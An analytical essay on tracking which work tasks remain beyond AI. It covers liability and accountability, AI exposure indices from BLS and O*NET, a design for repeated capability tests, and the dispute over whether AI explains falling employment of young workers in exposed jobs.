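Shao and colleagues call the workers' ratings "desired" levels, but the survey asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who thinks AI makes mistakes would also choose a high level. In the interviews, 28% of workers expressed concerns. Of those, 45% mentioned AI's accuracy or reliability and 16.3% its lack of human qualities. Much of the gap may therefore be disagreement about what AI can do, which better AI could reduce. The survey also didn't ask clients, whose wishes have more effect on whether a business keeps its staff.

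### Whether insurance could replace the person

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports a discussion in which software architects agreed that a human must always be accountable. An AI can't lose a licence or go to prison. One participant compared the work to self-driving cars, for which the law requires an identifiable person. But the group doubted that one person could answer for a huge AI-managed system. Either the company that supplies the AI would have to pay for damage, or the client would need enough staff to oversee it.

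Self-driving cars now better support the opposite view. California used to require a person in the driver's seat during tests on public roads. Since 2018, companies have been able to get permits for cars with nobody at the wheel, provided they can cover $5 million in damages. The rule changed as the cars' driving improved, and responsibility moved from a driver to a company.

Product liability can do something similar for other work. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, the usual harm from a bad audit. Private insurance could cover those losses if insurers can estimate how often the AI fails. They may hesitate because many errors could occur at once. A model that misapplies a tax rule could harm the clients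 of a thousand firms in the same week, whereas an accountant who makes the same mistake harms a few dozen clients.

Liability for harm is therefore probably the least durable reason to keep a person in the role, at least where money can make up for the harm. A judge's authority is much harder to replace, because an insurer can compensate a wrongly convicted person but can't make a machine's verdict legitimate. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), which argues for keeping people able to understand AI's work, also accepts that institutions may assign responsibility differently in the future.

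Organisations could still want someone to blame after the law stops requiring a person and the person stops being useful. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because the person takes the blame for a system they barely control. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), finance workers had to explain decisions that AI had made. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) warns smaller companies against using employees as "liability buffers". It says that a reviewer needs time, evidence, training and the authority to reject the AI's output, and is otherwise "formally responsible but practically powerless".

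### What a signature can hide

A signed audit report looks the same whether the signer's staff or AI did all the work. Suppose ten accountants prepare reports and one partner signs them. If AI took over the preparation, the partner's signature would still satisfy the law, and an index that marks accountants as necessary would not change. But the firm might need fewer accountants, depending on how long the partner spends checking the AI's work.

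Records of what the signing partner changed would be more informative than the signature. Frequent corrections would show that the preparation is still beyond AI. If there are no corrections, the partner may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked. Skilled people can miss AI's errors, as did the consultants who passed on GPT-4's wrong recommendation. To find out whether the partner missed any, another auditor would have to redo a sample of the signed reports without seeing the AI's version.

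## Tracking the remaining tasks over time

Redoing a sample of audits shows how well one AI system worked in one year, so someone has to repeat the exercise as the systems change. In 2026, economists still relied on the most widely used exposure scores, which date from 2023, partly because the measurement wasn't designed to be rerun, according to Mouchel and colleagues. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that newer measures also include the old ratings, such as Massenkoff and McCrory's, which uses Claude records from August and November 2025.

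The task list has changed too. Mouchel and colleagues could compare their scores with the 2023 ratings for only 18,200 of the 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET's February 2026 version.

### Three reasons a score can rise

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks of equal weight and raters call four of them exposed, for a score of 40%. A year later the score is 50%. Any of these changes could have caused the rise:

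| What changed | Exposed tasks | All tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Better AI speeds up one more task | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| O*NET drops two unexposed tasks that workers no longer do | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| A new rater or rubric reclassifies one borderline task | 5 | 10 | 50% |

AI improved in only one of these cases. When O*NET drops two tasks, the job has changed but AI can do no more than before, and when the rater changes, both the job and AI stay the same. Changes can also cancel out. If AI becomes able to speed up a fifth task in the same year that a stricter rater downgrades another, the score stays at 40%.

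Switching raters can easily change the results more than a year of AI progress does. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* reports that the three newer models Yin and colleagues compared agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) had nine models, including three generations of Google's Gemini and five versions of GPT, rate 44 British work tasks in each of 25 occupation groups. The tasks stay the same, so any difference between two models' ratings comes from the models. But a newer model may rate a task higher either because it judges differently or because its training data describes better AI, and the ratings alone don't show which.

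Researchers can address this by changing one thing at a time. Before replacing a model used as a rater, they can have the old and new models rate the same tasks against the same description of AI. If the old model gives 40% and the new one 46%, six percentage points of the next rise come from the switch. This comparison is possible only while the old model is available. Companies withdraw their proprietary models, which is a good reason to use open-weight models as raters.

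### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. It combined five sources, as BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains. For one of them, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the 2023 halved-time rubric.

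| Source | Evidence | Year of the AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Survey answers linking AI applications to abilities | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Ratings by people and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Ratings by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude records, filtered by the 2023 ratings | 2025 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Microsoft Copilot records | Mostly 2024 |

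BLS converts each source's scores into percentile ranks, where an occupation's rank is the share of occupations with a lower score. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two ranks from usage records. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 and usage ranks of 0.50 and 0.70 has medians of 0.80 and 0.60. A clustering algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. Where a source didn't cover an occupation, BLS estimated the missing rank from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. It estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks this way, across 75 occupations.

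The bureau says the categories do not forecast employment, wages, productivity, adoption or the replacement of workers, and do not separate automation from augmentation. A low category also doesn't mean an occupation is safe from future technology. The theoretical sources describe AI no later than mid-2023, and the usage records may lean toward early adopters.

Percentile ranks can also fail to show AI's progress. Suppose three occupations score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 one year and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 the next. AI can now affect far more of the work in all three, but their ranks stay the same. BLS could update every source each year and still miss any improvement that left the order of occupations unchanged.

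The five sources are also less independent than they look. Two of the three theoretical sources use the 2023 rubric, and the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so the theoretical median cannot fall outside the range those two set. The Claude records are also filtered using this rubric. The categories are therefore a sensible summary of existing research for someone choosing a career, but they provide no new evidence about what AI can do in 2026.

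### The sixteen indices proposed for O*NET

The review that Putka and colleagues wrote for the O*NET Center in June 2026 proposes up to sixteen indices, in four groups:

| Group | Indices | What they would rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | 1–4 | Whether AI has the knowledge and skills a job requires, and which software and advertised skills relate to AI |
| Task performance | 5–8 | Whether AI can automate or augment each task, and the occupation's tasks taken together |
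| Contextual performance | 9–12 | The same for behaviour such as helping colleagues |
| Overall performance | 13–16 | Whether AI can automate or augment the whole occupation, or a job as an employer advertises it |

Outside the first group, every automation index has a matching augmentation index. Separating the two would improve on the 2023 scores, which combine them. Rating an occupation's tasks together as well as one by one could also help identify tasks that depend on each other. There may be such tasks if AI seems able to automate nearly every task but not the occupation as a whole.

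Several language models would produce the ratings. Putka and colleagues argue that workers may not know what AI can do, that AI experts may not know the job, and that collecting human ratings for more than 800 occupations would be slow and expensive. Researchers could rerun the instructions whenever O*NET revised an occupation or new job advertisements arrived, and at regular intervals as AI improved. The review also recommends keeping past scores so users could follow an occupation from quarter to quarter.

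Each model would give every rating several times so that researchers could separate the variation between runs of one model from the variation between models. Researchers would also state in advance which indices should agree. For example, two measures of task automation should correlate more strongly with each other than with an index of contextual performance. Finally, they would compare the results with earlier indices and with the judgments of independent experts.

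Any replacement model would have to be at least as good as the one it replaced. But one of two equally good models can still give higher ratings than the other, so the O*NET Center would also need a period in which both rated the same tasks. Agreement with earlier indices is weak evidence of accuracy when those indices share mistakes.

None of the sixteen indices would test AI by having it attempt tasks. This is partly because the review was meant to find methods that could cover every occupation cheaply without relying on data from outside the government. Regular updates would keep the ratings current, but the ratings would still be opinions about descriptions of work.

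### A design for repeated tests

Two existing projects have parts of what a record of remaining tasks would need. The MIT survey by Mertens and colleagues has a stated quality standard, experienced judges and results dated by quarter. It has only about nine ratings per task, spread over many models. That is enough to measure progress across thousands of tasks, but not to show that a particular model can do a particular task. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tests AI on O*NET-based tasks that require tools, using 416 servers that connect a model to other software.

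A workable design could start with a random sample of 500 tasks, with each task's chance of selection proportional to its share of the country's working hours. Each sampled task then represents 0.2% of working time. The sample should include physical work and work for which someone must be accountable, even if nobody can test AI on it yet, because leaving it out would make AI look more capable than it is.

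Testers should keep the same tasks from one round to the next. Suppose AI passes 35% of 500 tasks one year and 40% the next, with 25 new passes and no new failures. The margin of error on that five-point rise is about two points if the tasks stay the same, but it would be about six with a fresh sample of 500 each year, and the rise could be due to chance. A fixed sample slowly becomes outdated as jobs change, so testers could replace a tenth of the tasks each year and report results for the old and new samples side by side.

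Testers have to keep the test cases for each task hidden, because a correct answer doesn't show that a model can do the task if the answer was in its training data. They can't keep the cases completely secret from a company that runs its model on its own servers, so they should use some of the cases only once.

People from the occupation should help set the standard before any test begins, and experienced workers should attempt the same cases. Each task needs many cases, because an AI that gets 20 out of 20 right could still have a true error rate of 14%. Ruling out an error rate above 5%, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 cases without a mistake. For 500 tasks that means 30,000 graded cases per model, though testers could save much of the work by stopping once a model has made too many mistakes to pass.

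For each result, evaluators should record the model, its version and the date, along with the tools, instructions and budget it had. Testing more models makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If ten models each have an independent 5% chance of passing a task by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A model that passes should therefore have to pass again on new cases before the task comes off the list.

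Running one old open-weight model, unchanged, in every round would also help. If it passes 20% of the tasks one year and 23% the next, the cases have probably become easier or the graders more lenient, and some of the newer models' gains may have the same cause.

Testers should record the reason for every failure. The AI may have misunderstood the request, lacked a fact that nobody had written down, been unable to operate the software, or run out of time. Testers should also record why any task went untested, such as the lack of a suitable robot or a project that takes nine months, and list legal barriers in a separate column.

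These notes would show which failures to retry first when a new model improves at a particular skill, such as operating software. A full round still has to repeat the tasks that AI already passed, because a new version can get worse at some of them. Given how fast benchmark scores have risen, a full round every six months seems reasonable for desk work. Once a year may be enough for physical work.

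### Bounds on the hours beyond AI

Even a good record will have gaps, and it should report them. Suppose an occupation's tasks fill 100 working hours. AI has passed tests on tasks that take up 35 of these hours and failed on tasks that take up 15, and nobody has tested the other 50. Then

hours failed ≤ hours beyond AI ≤ hours failed + hours untested

so between 15 and 65 hours are beyond AI. All 65 count as remaining tasks, but AI has failed on only 15.

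AI failed on 15 of the 50 tested hours, or 30%. If the testers chose the tested tasks at random, a single estimate of 30 of the full 100 hours can reasonably replace the range. If they began with tasks that come as text and are easy to grade, as testers usually do, the failure rate among the untested hours could be much higher.

The range can move in surprising ways. In the table, testers first examine another 20 hours of work, of which AI passes 12 and fails 8. A better model then passes 10 of the hours that AI had previously failed.

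| | Passed | Failed | Untested | Hours beyond AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 35 | 15 | 50 | 15 to 65 |
| More tasks tested | 47 | 23 | 30 | 23 to 53 |
| Better model | 57 | 13 | 30 | 13 to 43 |

When the testers examine more tasks, the lower bound rises from 15 to 23 and the number of passed hours rises by 12, although AI's abilities have not changed. Only the later rise in passed hours, from 47 to 57, comes from progress in AI. A record that published only the totals would mix the effect of more testing with progress in AI.

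The bounds also rely on each result correctly showing whether AI can do the task. A failure caused by poor tools makes the lower bound too high, and a lucky pass makes the upper bound too low.

### Why employment and wages cannot be the yardstick

Employment figures look like a cheaper way to follow AI's progress, since governments and payroll companies already collect them. The best-known attempt is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. It sorts occupations into fifths by GPT-4's 2023 ratings of their exposure to AI.

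Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% overall, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

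The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate work. Base pay has changed little.

The study's headline figure has risen from 13%, in data through July 2025, to 19% now, but two of those six percentage points come from a change of method. The 13% came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. By the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

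The same economists call their results descriptive, not causal, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) go further and doubt that AI is the main cause. Using monthly unemployment insurance claims, they find that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and then levelled off. A model that ignores interest rates shows a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's launch, but that effect is no longer significant once they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates.

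Job advertisements fit this account. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve was just beginning a series of interest rate increases that totaled more than five percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

However, unemployment claims miss most graduates who never find a first job, because they usually can't claim. This matters because the payroll study found reduced hiring of young people. Frank and colleagues therefore examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the difference again appeared before ChatGPT's release.

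Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they control for how sensitive occupations are to rates. Frank and colleagues' unemployment data end in October 2025, so the data don't cover the latest widening. Interest rates seem a good explanation for the 2022 downturn but a weaker one for the widening in 2026.

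Other data don't settle the matter. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (2026) cites Tucker's analysis of government records, which found a 12.4% decline for workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees.

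Even if economists agreed on the cause, employment would be a poor measure of what AI can do, because it also depends on demand. Suppose AI halves the hours needed for each translation. The same AI ability could then reduce translators' total hours by a quarter if lower prices raise demand by 50%, leave them unchanged if demand doubles, or increase them by half if demand triples.

The connection can be weak, even in BLS's own figures. According to TechInformed, customer service representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations in the "very high" category. But BLS projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers. It also projects a fall of nearly 28% for telephone operators, but attributes this to automated phone systems. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*,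 the projections assume technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, so they can't show whether AI is advancing faster.

Average wages can even rise when a firm employs fewer people. A firm with five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000 pays $75,000 on average. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $81,250, although nobody has had a raise. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that AI had made the staff more valuable.

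Employment data are still useful for deciding which occupations to test first. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab plans to update the payroll figures every month, and EDD, California's employment agency, is working to combine its own data with exposure measures like BLS's. A sudden fall in hiring in an occupation would be a good reason to test its tasks sooner.

Test records could help with the dispute over causes. Frank and colleagues argue that no single date separates the periods before and after AI, because the models improved continuously and employers may respond to what they expect AI to do. A record of when models passed each test would give each occupation its own timeline. If hiring of young bookkeepers fell a year before any model could do their main tasks, AI's ability to replace them would be an unlikely cause, though employers' expectations might still be one.
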